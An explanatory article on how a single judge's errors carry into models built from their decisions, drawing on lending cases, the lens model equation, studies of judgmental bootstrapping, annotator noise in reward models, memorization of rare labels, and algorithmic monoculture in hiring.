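# How one person's judgment errors are repeated when a model makes the decisions

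## What happens when one person's judgment is handed to a model?

Lenders, employers and AI developers leave many decisions to models built from the judgment of particular people, such as a credit team, a hiring manager or a group of paid raters. A model's judge is the person or team whose decisions, labels or rules go into it. Encoding is the step that turns the judge's decisions into the model, either by someone writing down rules and weights or by a computer learning them from past decisions or preferences. Encoding can preserve the judge's mistakes as well as their skill, and a mistake that one person used to make a few times a week may then recur in every case of the same kind.

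A loan officer may put great faith in prestigious employers. *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a 2025 settlement between the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office and the student lender Earnest Operations, describes underwriters (the staff who assess loan applications) who worked on the theory that certain careers, degrees and jobs predict a high income. They could give better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm, even when the lender's own scoring model pointed to a higher rate. Earnest denies the office's allegations.

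It is hard to show that such a discount is wrong in a single decision, because one lawyer's repayment or default proves very little. One officer also can't do much damage. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, studied credit officers at a large bank who each handled an average of 46 requests a day. At that pace, an officer working 250 days a year would need about 87 years to decide a million cases, and colleagues who don't apply the discount would be deciding other applications differently during that time.

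If the lender builds a model from this officer's files, with the applicant's employer as an input, the model learns to associate large law firms with low rates. It then gives the discount to every applicant from such a firm, but never to a lawyer in a two-person practice with the same income and debts. The model can process a million applications without anyone examining the officer's habit again. At the bank Baer and Schnall studied, an algorithm already settled 64,950 of the 95,041 requests logged in March 2016, mostly the straightforward ones.

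### The routes from judgment to model

Sometimes people choose a model's variables and weights by hand. In a scorecard, each fact about an applicant adds or subtracts points, and the total determines approval or price. Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard, and its staff picked the variables and weights they thought would predict default. One variable was the Cohort Default Rate, a US Department of Education figure for the average rate of loan defaults at a college. Applicants therefore gained or lost points for how other people from their college had repaid. The staff used their own judgment to decide whether to include the rate and how many points it was worth.

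Lenders also write automatic rejection rules, which Earnest called knockout rules. Until June 2023, one of these rules declined anyone who did not have at least a green card. It did so before they had submitted a full application and without assessing whether they could repay. On a scorecard, a high income can make up for a poor college score, but nothing can make up for failing a knockout rule, so a misjudgment in the rule affects every applicant it covers.

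A model can also learn from past decisions. The developer gives a computer old files and the decision on each, and the computer searches for the combination of inputs that best reproduces those decisions. This works even if nobody knows what the judge's habits are. The Attorney General's Office alleges that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. A developer who has repayment records can train the model to predict repayment instead of the judge's decisions, although the judge still chose which borrowers received the loans in those records.

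Developers of language models often rely on preference comparisons, in which people pick the better of two answers.

Finally, an organisation can have a language model apply written principles or instructions to each case. Earnest's human underwriters worked from a similar document, a policy with a five-page appendix that listed factors to consider but didn't explain how to balance them. Internal messages show that underwriters were at times unsure whether to approve or decline. Different people weigh such factors differently. A language model given the same five pages would also have to weigh them without guidance, but it would probably do so in much the same way in every file.

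Real systems combine these routes. Earnest's process had three stages, all of which used models and the first two of which also used knockout rules. Until 2018, underwriters could in practice override the result.

### Error, bias and noise

The vocabulary for sorting a judge's mistakes comes largely from the 2021 book *Noise*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. An error is the gap between a judgment and the right answer. Bias is the average of the errors, and noise is their variability. Their *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* compares the two to target shooting, where a biased team's shots land close together but away from the bullseye, while a noisy team's shots scatter around it. Bias in this sense need not involve prejudice. A sales team whose forecasts average two points too high is biased. In an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel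 Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman stressed that bias and noise count equally towards total error, and that noise, unlike bias, never shows in a single decision, only when several judgments of the same kind are compared.

Suppose three loan officers each quote an interest rate for the same three applicants, whose incomes, debts and repayment records are alike.

| | Lawyer at a large firm | Restaurant owner | Nurse | Officer's average |
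|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 6% | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Officer B | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Officer C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Officer C charges everyone two points more than Officer B does. This difference between judges' averages is called level noise.

Officers A and B have the same average rate, but A charges the lawyer two points less than B and the restaurant owner two points more. A manager who checked only averages would miss this difference. It is an example of stable pattern noise, a judge's lasting personal way of reacting to certain features of a case. If the same files came back in six months, A would quote 6% and 10% again.

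Occasion noise is variation within one person's judgments. Officer A quotes the nurse 8% at nine in the morning, but 9% when reading an identical file after a long day. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, count occasion noise as part of pattern noise, so the word "stable" is needed to identify the part that recurs.

The nine quotes in the table average about 8.7%. If 8% is the right rate for all three applicants, the office as a whole also has a bias of roughly 0.7 points towards charging too much.

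Measurements from working institutions suggest that none of this is rare. Kahneman and his co-authors cite a study of US asylum cases, allotted to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. At Baer and Schnall's bank, the officers decided whether to ease the repayment terms of existing business loans. The analysis could separate personal tendency from seniority for 25 officers, and 17 of them leaned strongly towards approval or rejection after allowing for loan size, credit rating and other risk factors. Both findings are differences of level, meaning how lenient each person was overall. Because the bank analysis gave each officer a single tendency, it could not have detected an officer who was lenient with one kind of business and hard on another.

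The same bank's decisions are evidence of occasion noise. A typical request had about a 36% chance of approval before 11 a.m. and about 32% between 1 and 2 p.m. A workflow system assigned the cases, so officers could not save difficult ones for later. The cause of this variation is less well established than the variation itself. Baer and Schnall attributed the dip to fatigue, but they did not know when officers took breaks, and *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, which examined how urgently nurses rated incoming calls, found no effect of fatigue.

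Pattern noise gets less attention than the other two, but in many cases it is the largest of the three, according to Sibony and Sunstein in *Noise*, a summary of the book. They trace it to people's values, preferences and tastes.

Officer A's treatment of lawyers is an idiosyncratic error, meaning one that other competent judges would not make on the same case. It is also a systematic error, because Officer A makes it every time that kind of case comes up. Errors that are both idiosyncratic and systematic are the main concern when a lender builds a model from one judge's decisions.

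### How comparisons become a reward model

A loan eventually turns out well or badly, but for most answers from a language model, no later event shows whether the answer was good. Nobody has a formula for quality either, so developers rely on human opinion. A widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes, the developer first trains this model further on good answers that people have written.

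The next group is the annotators, who are paid to label or compare outputs. In a comparison, an annotator sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that comparisons help with the inconsistency of scores such as marks out of ten. A generous annotator and a strict one may give very different marks and still agree on which answer is better, so comparing removes much of the level noise. It does not reduce pattern noise, because an annotator who prefers confident answers will keep choosing them.

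The developer then fits a reward model to these choices. A reward model is usually a language model altered to take in a question and an answer and return a single score. Its early scores mean little, but where they disagree with an annotator's choice, the training procedure adjusts the model to raise the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. Over many pairs, the scores come to match most of the choices. Developers need the reward model because human comparisons are slow and expensive, and it can score answers that no annotator has seen.

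In the last step, the language model writes answers to a large number of questions, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Nobody has to read the answers at this stage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an additional penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. Developers can also repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers and refitting the reward model. Before the approach was applied to text, Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons of short clips in 2017 to train systems for Atari games and simulated robots. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons, so the annotators' choices still decide what counts as better.

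If the annotators lean slightly towards answers laid out as numbered lists, the reward model will tend to score lists higher, including on subjects for which no annotator compared answers. It is hard to know how much annotators differ in such leanings without asking several people about the same item. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, had many people label the same everyday statements and questions, for instance by saying whether "He drinks milk" is plausible, and found appreciable level and pattern noise even under laboratory conditions. Those labels were used to test AI systems, not to train them, but if people differ over questions this plain, they are unlikely to agree more closely about which of two essays is better.

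### Consistent and right, or consistent and wrong

The main argument for encoding a person's judgment in a model is consistency. An algorithm that receives the same inputs should produce the same outputs, and Sibony and Sunstein consider this a large part of why algorithms perform as well as they do. (A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so its answers vary, but a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time.) According to the review *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, inconsistency typically limits the quality of human judgment more than cognitive bias does. Removing it is one reason a model of a person's judgments often outperforms that person. In *Governing by Algorithm*, Sunstein (2022) argues that algorithms prevent unequal treatment by eliminating noise, but he also warns that they can encode or perpetuate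 discrimination.

The three loan officers illustrate both effects. If the lender builds its model from Officer B's judgments, it charges everyone the correct 8%, and the office's noise and bias both disappear. If it uses Officer C's, everyone overpays by two points. If it uses Officer A's, the average rate is right, but every restaurant owner overpays and every lawyer at a large firm underpays. All three models are perfectly consistent. Officer A's quirk was noise when three officers shared the work, but a model of Officer A repeats it consistently. A restaurant owner who once had a one in three chance of reaching Officer B and getting the right rate now has none, and trying another lender will not help if it relies on the same model or a similar one.

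A person's errors also become harder to notice when a model repeats them. Kahneman and his co-authors note that someone who sees only the back of a target can tell whether the shots are scattered, but not whether a tight cluster has hit the bullseye. Disagreement between judges is therefore a useful warning, which is lost when one model makes every decision. *Noise*, an article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues that preceded the book, describes a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial firm, received very different quotes and took the business to a competitor. If both offices had used the same model, the quotes would have matched, whether or not they were right.

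Long before machine learning was common, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to do the initial screening of applicants. The school hoped partly to eliminate inconsistencies in how its admissions staff worked, according to a 1988 *British Medical Journal* editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, an online catalogue of harms involving AI. In December 1986 two senior lecturers told the Commission for Racial Equality that the program discriminated unfairly against women and people with non-European-sounding names. The program had reproduced the bias in the staff's own selections and introduced no new bias.

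## Which of a person's errors does the model keep, and which does it remove?

A model trained on a person's decisions usually keeps the errors that the person repeats on similar cases and removes the errors that come and go. If a loan officer consistently marks down restaurant owners, the model learns to mark them down too. Tiredness and mood raise the officer's ratings in some files and lower them in others, so their effects largely cancel out over hundreds of files. Psychologists expressed this in an equation in the 1960s and have since applied it to hundreds of judgment tasks, from psychiatric diagnosis to weather forecasting.

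### The lens model equation

The equation comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which treats a person's judgment and the outcome they are trying to predict as separate results of the same cues, the recorded facts about a case. Suppose a loan officer has rated 500 applicants from their income, debts and repayment history, and the lender later finds out how well each one repaid. A statistician can then run two regressions, each of which finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to a set of numbers. One regression predicts repayment, and the other predicts the officer's ratings. The weighted sum from the second regression is the model of the judge, and a statistician can build it without knowing who repaid.

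Each regression splits its target into a predicted part and a remainder that the weighted cues can't account for:

repayment = predicted repayment + remainder

rating = predicted rating + remainder

Four correlations describe how these pieces are related. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Symbol | Correlation between | What it measures |
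|---|---|---|
| Re | predicted and actual repayment | how well the cues can predict the outcome |
| Rs | predicted and actual ratings | how closely the officer keeps to one fixed weighting |
| G | predicted repayment and predicted ratings | how well the officer's weights match the best ones |
| C | the two remainders | whether the officer's departures from that weighting reflect something real |

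The officer's accuracy, which psychologists call validity, is the correlation between the ratings and repayment. To derive it, put both on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is then the average of rating times repayment. Replacing each with its two parts and multiplying out gives four products:

- Predicted rating times predicted repayment averages G·Re·Rs, because on this scale the two predicted parts have standard deviations of Rs and Re.
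- The two products that pair a predicted part with a remainder average zero, because a regression leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the cues.
- Remainder times remainder averages C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²), because the variance of each remainder is whatever the predicted part leaves over from 1.

Adding these up gives the lens model equation:

judge's validity = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

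Now let the model replace the officer. It always follows its own weighting, so Rs becomes 1 and the last term vanishes:

model's validity = G·Re

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, subtracted one from the other to find out when a model will beat the person behind it. The condition is

G·Re·(1−Rs) > C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

The left side is the accuracy the officer loses through inconsistency. The right side is the accuracy the officer gains from insights that no weighted sum of these cues can express, such as realising that heavy debt is fairly harmless for a surgeon about to finish training.

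An officer who gives a cue the wrong weight has a lower G, and because G is in both formulas, the model keeps the full loss of validity. Occasion noise lowers Rs, which is not in the model's formula, so the model removes this error. An officer's general harshness is in neither formula, because correlations ignore averages. An officer who charges everybody two points too much could have perfect validity, and the model would overcharge by the same amount through the constant that a regression adds to its weighted sum.

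Rs also reflects some stable habits, not only occasion noise. Suppose an officer holds a career gap against applicants over 50 but ignores it in younger ones. A weighted sum can't express this habit, so it ends up in the remainder, and a linear model discards it along with the noise. A more flexible model, which can learn combinations of cues, could keep it. Most of the research on models of judges used linear ones, so it probably understates how many personal quirks a modern model would pick up.

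### Twenty-nine psychologists and their models

Goldberg tested the condition on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, each with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Each patient had a profile of 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses, then checked both the psychologist's ratings and the model's against the diagnoses.

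The typical psychologist had a validity of .28, and the typical model .31. 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. The judges' average values were .68 for G, .46 for Re, .77 for Rs and .08 for C. With these values, the left side of the condition is about .07 and the right side about .05, so the models' validity should be .02 to .03 higher, which roughly matches the observed difference of .03.

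The result held on new cases. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the other nine tenths, 72% of the models were still more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. But a psychologist's random errors cancel out only if the model is built from enough cases. For 200 patients from one clinic, the models' average lead was .05 when they were built from all the profiles and .01 when they were built from only 33. With so few profiles, some of the psychologists' random errors end up in the models' weights.

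Averaging the psychologists' ratings improved accuracy more than modelling them did. The mean of all 29 ratings of each profile had a validity of .35, which was .07 higher than the typical psychologist's, while modelling added .03. A model of one psychologist removes that person's inconsistency but keeps the unusual weights they give to particular scores. Averaging reduces both errors, because one psychologist may give too much weight to a score that another gives too little.

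A linear model of the averaged ratings reached .33, slightly less than the averaged ratings themselves. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the model could remove little more, and it lost some real skill that didn't fit a weighted sum. It still beat the typical model of a single psychologist. Goldberg therefore suggested modelling the group average where it would cost too much to have every expert judge every case.

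A lender gets some of this benefit by training a model on files from many officers, provided that the officers handled similar applications. If one officer handled all the restaurant applications, the files contain no other officer's decisions about restaurants, and the model copies that officer's habits with nothing to offset them.

Neither method corrects a mistake that all the judges share. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges have "common misconceptions" about some piece of information, a model of them will misuse it too. A model of a poor judge is also still poor. The least accurate psychologist had a validity of .14, and that person's model had a validity of .16. A regression fitted to the actual diagnoses reached .46, higher than any of the 29 judges or their models. Modelling a judge is therefore mainly useful where good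 outcome data don't exist.

### How general is the advantage?

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined five decades of lens model research, covering 259 task environments from 78 papers and almost 320,000 individual judgments. The mean validity was .64 for the models and .55 for the judges. These figures come from the working paper, and the published version (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 environments from 86 papers.

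The models' lead was larger when the outcome was more predictable, when the judges were less consistent and when they had less expertise. It was smaller when people had to work out the cues themselves instead of being given them, perhaps because finding the relevant facts is a large part of what skilled judges do. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the lead from each study's published averages and did not test the models on new cases. About four fifths of the environments were laboratory tasks. Many experimental papers did not report C, the term that favours the judge, and Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero in those cases.

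A later meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), found a slightly smaller advantage. "Bootstrapping" here means replacing judges with models of themselves. The meta-analysis left out studies in which judges received feedback, on the grounds that people rarely get it in real life. In the remaining 35 studies and 52 tasks, models raised validity by .07 on average and did better than the judges in 42 of the tasks. When three experienced loan officers assessed whether companies could repay a loan, their models' validity was higher than theirs by .09 for large firms and .02 for small ones. But in a hiring task, 16 managers predicted the success of life insurance salesmen better than their models did, by .08.

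Who benefits most is less clear. The average gain was .12 for novices and .03 for experts, and the experts' 95% confidence interval ran from −.07 to .10, so their true gain could be zero. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error and similar distortions, the overall gain rose to .23 and the order reversed, with experts gaining .22 and novices .17. The corrected figures cover only 44 tasks, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. A check for unpublished studies suggested that 12 tasks might be missing, and allowing for them raised the uncorrected estimate from .07 to .10.

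Even where a model predicts better than the judge it is based on, the judge's weights may account for little of the improvement. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares models of judges with formulas whose weights were chosen at random. In these formulas, people chose only the direction of each cue, for example that higher test scores count in a student's favour. Other formulas gave every cue the same weight. The table shows the validities.

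| Task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Value of ellipses in an experiment | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

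Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better in all five tasks. The models' advantage in these studies therefore came mostly from applying any sensible formula consistently. The models kept the judges' views about which cues matter most, and this made them less accurate than models with equal weights.

Dawes knew of one published study in which the models did not beat the people they were based on. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which 30 of 60 companies would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling the financial ratios, several of which had a few extreme values, and found that 72% of the models then beat their officers. So the way a developer prepares the cues can determine whether the model or the person is more accurate. A single ratio, assets to liabilities,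 did better than both the officers and their models, classifying 80% of the companies correctly.

Overall validity is also fairly insensitive to errors in the weights. If two cues are unrelated, a formula that counts the first twice as heavily as the second still correlates at .80 with one that does the opposite. An officer can have badly wrong weights and still rank most applicants sensibly. This hurts people whose main strength is the cue that the officer undervalues, and a model of the officer will undervalue it for every one of them.

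### How a tendency becomes a rule

The lens model deals with ratings on a scale. Many real decisions are yes or no, and in those a model can do more than preserve a person's habit.

Suppose 5 million people apply for a loan and, to keep the arithmetic simple, all of them would repay it. Of these, 100,000 (2%) have a career gap. A judge who distrusts career gaps wrongly declines 60% of them. The judge also wrongly declines 5% of the other applicants at random, through haste or fatigue.

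A developer trains a model on a large sample of this judge's decisions and has it give the more likely answer for each kind of applicant. The judge said yes to 95% of ordinary applicants, so the model approves all of them, and the random errors disappear. The judge said no to most applicants with a career gap, so if the model can identify this group, it declines everyone in it.

| Wrongly declined | Judge | Model |
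|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million applicants without a career gap | 245,000 | 0 |
| 100,000 applicants with a career gap | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 305,000 | 100,000 |

The model makes about a third as many mistakes as the judge, but all of them are wrongful refusals of people with a career gap. The judge would have approved loans for 40,000 of these 100,000 people, while the model refuses them all. If the judge had declined 40% of them instead of 60%, the model would have approved the whole group, and its decisions would have shown none of the judge's prejudice.

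The tipping point depends on how the lender uses the model. If the lender approves only applicants whom the model gives at least a 70% chance of a yes from the judge, the group with a 40% refusal rate fails as well, because its chance is only 60%. The outcome also depends on whether the model can tell the group apart. If nothing in the data reveals a career gap, the model sees a single population with a refusal rate of 6.1% and approves everyone. Adding employment dates to the data, which might look like a harmless improvement, would give the model the means to learn the prejudice. Developers of résumé-screening models often have to learn from similar mixtures of habit and chance. (Training a language model against a reward model can exaggerate a slight preference by a different route, because it favours whatever scores highest.)

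Research on generative models, which produce text or game moves, supports the same logic. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model which reproduces its sources' answers in the same proportions can never outperform the best of them, because it copies their errors at the same rate. It also proves that if an expert is basically right but sometimes answers at random, a model that always picks the most likely answer will do better than the expert. Developers control this choice with a setting called temperature. At 1, the model picks answers in the proportions it has learned, and close to 0, it nearly always picks the most likely one.

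Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature close to 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers think a weak player resembles a better one who blunders at random, but that players rated 1500 differ from those rated 2000 by more than random blunders. The 1500-rated players' moves were less varied, and the model would have kept any weaknesses they shared.

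When a question has many possible answers, a model trained on very poor judges can still be accurate. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts about a fictional world and held false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. The experts' false beliefs were independent of one another, so their wrong answers were spread over many alternatives while the right answer recurred. At a temperature of 1, the model did about as well as the experts. Abreu and colleagues warn that real people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, which a majority vote won't remove. Errors are also harder to remove from yes-or-no decisions, because every mistake falls on the same wrong answer.

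### Rare lapses that survive

Some passing lapses do get into a model, most simply when the cause of the lapse is among the inputs. At the bank whose credit officers approved fewer requests in the early afternoon than in the morning, a model that received the time of each request could learn to count early afternoon against the customer, even though the dip came from the officers' working day.

A model can also keep a random error when the training data contain too few similar files to outweigh it. For example, a judge might decide any given file wrongly 5% of the time, at random. If the training data contain 11 files of the same kind, the chance that most of them carry the wrong decision is less than one in 100,000. With three files it is about 0.7%, and with one file it is 5%. Across 1,000 kinds of applicant with one file each, the model would have only a wrong decision to learn from for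 about 50 kinds.

This situation is common because many datasets have a long tail of unusual cases, which are individually rare but numerous in total. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that an accurate model has to memorize the labels of such cases. A label is the recorded answer for a training example, such as "decline". A model has memorized a label if it gives that answer when trained on the example but probably wouldn't otherwise. The amount of memorization is the difference between the probability of that answer with the example in the training data and the probability without it. If 95% of models trained with an applicant's file decline that applicant, and only 10% of models trained without it do, the value is 0.85.

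Suppose a lender's 50,000 past files include only one beekeeper, whose income all arrives in two months of the year. The officer would normally approve such an applicant but was exhausted that day and refused. From one file, the algorithm cannot distinguish between a mistake, a one-off case, and the only example so far of a small group that will appear again. As long as the label is more likely to be right than wrong, memorizing it is the better choice. If beekeepers make up one in 50,000 applicants, there will be about 100 among the next 5 million, and the model may decline them all because of one decision the officer made while exhausted. If the files had included many beekeepers, the other decisions would have revealed the right answer, and memorizing the exception would have been unnecessary or even harmful.

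In Feldman's theory, a model that ignores one-off cases makes more errors. In a worked example with 50,000 training examples and a typical long-tailed distribution, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. An algorithm that failed to fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of around 15%. Restricting memorization can also hurt small groups most, because the model has few other examples of them to learn from. A developer who keeps a model from memorizing the exhausted officer's mistake may also keep it from learning the correct decisions on other unusual applicants.

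Evidence for this comes from image recognition. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained thousands of models on random subsets of standard image collections and compared those that had seen a given picture with those that hadn't. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training pictures had a memorization value of at least .3. The heavily memorized pictures were a mixture of unusual examples and wrongly labelled ones. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,462 test pictures on which the model's accuracy depended substantially on at least one memorized training picture. For 1,298 of these, it depended on exactly one.

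The extent of memorization depends on the data and the model, so findings from photographs may not apply to loan files. Memorization played a much smaller role in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples of each. A linear model with 11 weights, like those in Goldberg's study, cannot store the decision on one strange file among hundreds. Where wrong labels are common, memorizing them can make a model less accurate overall, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025). But it is hard to remove only the mislabelled examples, because a high memorization value does not distinguish a mislabelled rare example from a useful one, as *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, notes.

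Finally, a model can repeat a lapse that someone wrote into its rules. Training on many past decisions cancels out noise, but a person may write a rule or set a scorecard's points only once. Suppose a credit manager means to reject applicants with three missed payments in the past year, but is distracted and types "one". If 1% of 5 million creditworthy applicants have missed a single payment, the model will reject 50,000 people because of the typo.

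A passing mood can have the same effect as a typing error. Suppose a manager would deduct 15 points for a college's poor repayment record on a gloomy day and 10 on a cheerful one, but has to enter a single number on the scorecard. If the manager judged each applicant individually, the variation due to mood would be occasion noise. But if the manager fills in the scorecard on a gloomy day, every applicant from that college loses 15 points, and a colleague reading the scorecard couldn't tell that the penalty might as easily have been 10.

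## Why can one shared error be worse than the same number of scattered ones?

When a lender builds a model from one randomly chosen judge, the expected number of errors stays the same. But the errors now happen all together or not at all, and they fall on the same people wherever those people apply.

Suppose 1 in 100 loan officers wrongly declines restaurant owners, and a million creditworthy restaurant owners apply for loans. If a different officer, chosen at random, handles each application, officers with this flaw will wrongly decline about 10,000 owners. The standard deviation of that number, a measure of its typical distance from the average, is √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100, so the total will nearly always be between 9,700 and 10,300.

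Now suppose the lender picks one officer at random and builds a model that copies that officer exactly. There is a 99% chance that the model wrongly declines nobody and a 1% chance that it wrongly declines all one million people. The average number of wrong declines is still 10,000, but the standard deviation is about 99,500.

A real office is in between, because each officer handles many files. If 100 officers decide 10,000 of these cases each, the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 9,950. The office would make more than 50,000 errors only if at least six officers had the flaw, and the chance of that is less than one in a thousand.

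Encoding is therefore risky but usually turns out well, and a lender that cares only about the average number of errors has no reason to avoid it. The case against it depends on harm growing faster than the number of errors, as it often does for a single applicant. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) points out that the difference between no acceptances and one is typically much greater than the difference between one and two.

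Suppose a well-qualified applicant with a career gap applies to ten employers. Each judge has a 1 in 10 chance of having a flaw that makes them reject people with such gaps. The table compares ten employers that each have a separate judge with ten that all use a model of the same judge.

| Wrongful rejections | Ten separate judges | One shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 90% |
| One or two | 58% | 0% |
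| Three to nine | 7% | 0% |
| All ten | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

The applicant can expect one wrongful rejection on average, whether the ten employers use separate judges or share one. Sharing a judge even raises the chance of no wrongful rejections from 35% to 90%. But it also raises the chance of ten wrongful rejections from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10. Someone who needs one job can still get it after two wrongful rejections, while ten leave them unemployed.

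The usual accuracy measures can't detect this difference. Toups and colleagues imagine three companies and ten excellent candidates, of whom each company wrongly rejects two. Each company's error rate is 20%, whichever two it rejects. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no offers, but if each company rejects different people, everyone gets at least two offers.

### How many opinions are ten opinions worth?

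Shared errors also make a second opinion less useful. Suppose ten reviewers score the same loan application and the lender averages their scores. Averaging offsets their independent errors, but not a harshness that all ten learned from the same manager.

A short calculation shows how much is lost. Let k be the number of reviewers, σ² the variance of each reviewer's error (the square of its standard deviation) and ρ the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. The variance of their average error is

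σ² × (1 + (k−1)ρ) / k

For independent reviewers ρ is 0, and the variance is σ²/k. The effective number of opinions is the number of independent reviewers whose average would be equally precise:

effective number = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

With ten reviewers and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of independent reviewers is 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Hiring more reviewers barely helps because, according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.6 the limit is about 1.67, and 100 reviewers count as only 1.66. At a correlation of 0.1, ten reviewers count as 5.3 independent ones. If all ten use the same model, ρ is 1 and they count as one.

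Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. Language models that check each other's work have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent judges.

The correlation in the formula is between errors, not opinions. If ten reviewers approve a strong applicant because each noticed the applicant's strengths, they agree completely but share no error. The lender therefore can't tell from agreement alone whether it has ten separate opinions or one repeated ten times.

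### How a more accurate algorithm can make hiring worse

A shared model can make decisions worse overall even when it is more accurate than each judge it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved this for a simple job market. Algorithmic monoculture is their term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, and later researchers also use it when the algorithms are only similar.

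In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, which the firms can't observe. Each firm gets a ranking of the candidates from either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still free. The two human evaluators make independent errors, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get identical rankings.

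Suppose three candidates are worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to whichever firm hires them. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If this factor is 2 for the human evaluators and 2.15 for the algorithm, an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 59% of the time. The table gives the expected value of a firm's hire.

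| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | $62,100 | $61,500 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $63,600 | $61,700 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each can expect $61,700, about $400 less than if both had kept their evaluators.

The loss arises because firms that share an algorithm don't assess the candidates separately. With two evaluators, the firm that hires first may overlook the best candidate, but the other firm's evaluator makes a new judgment and may well hire them. Neither firm hires the best candidate if the shared algorithm ranks them last. In this example, the best candidate goes unhired 11.6% of the time with two evaluators and 12.9% with the shared algorithm.

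Kleinberg and Raghavan liken the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everybody's journey because each driver has a reason to use it. They prove that under two conditions, however accurate the evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though they would hire better if neither used it. The Mallows model always meets these conditions, but some other patterns of error don't. In one standard ranking model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in an example with 15 candidates, a firm does slightly better by using the same ranking as its competitor. An algorithm that is far more accurate than the evaluators improves hiring even when everyone uses it.

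The losses are also modest in most of their examples. The loss is about 4% in one, and in another, with three firms and four candidates, the expected value of a hire falls only from about .552 to .551 on a scale from 0 to 1. Losses this small could persist for years because no sudden failure draws attention to them.

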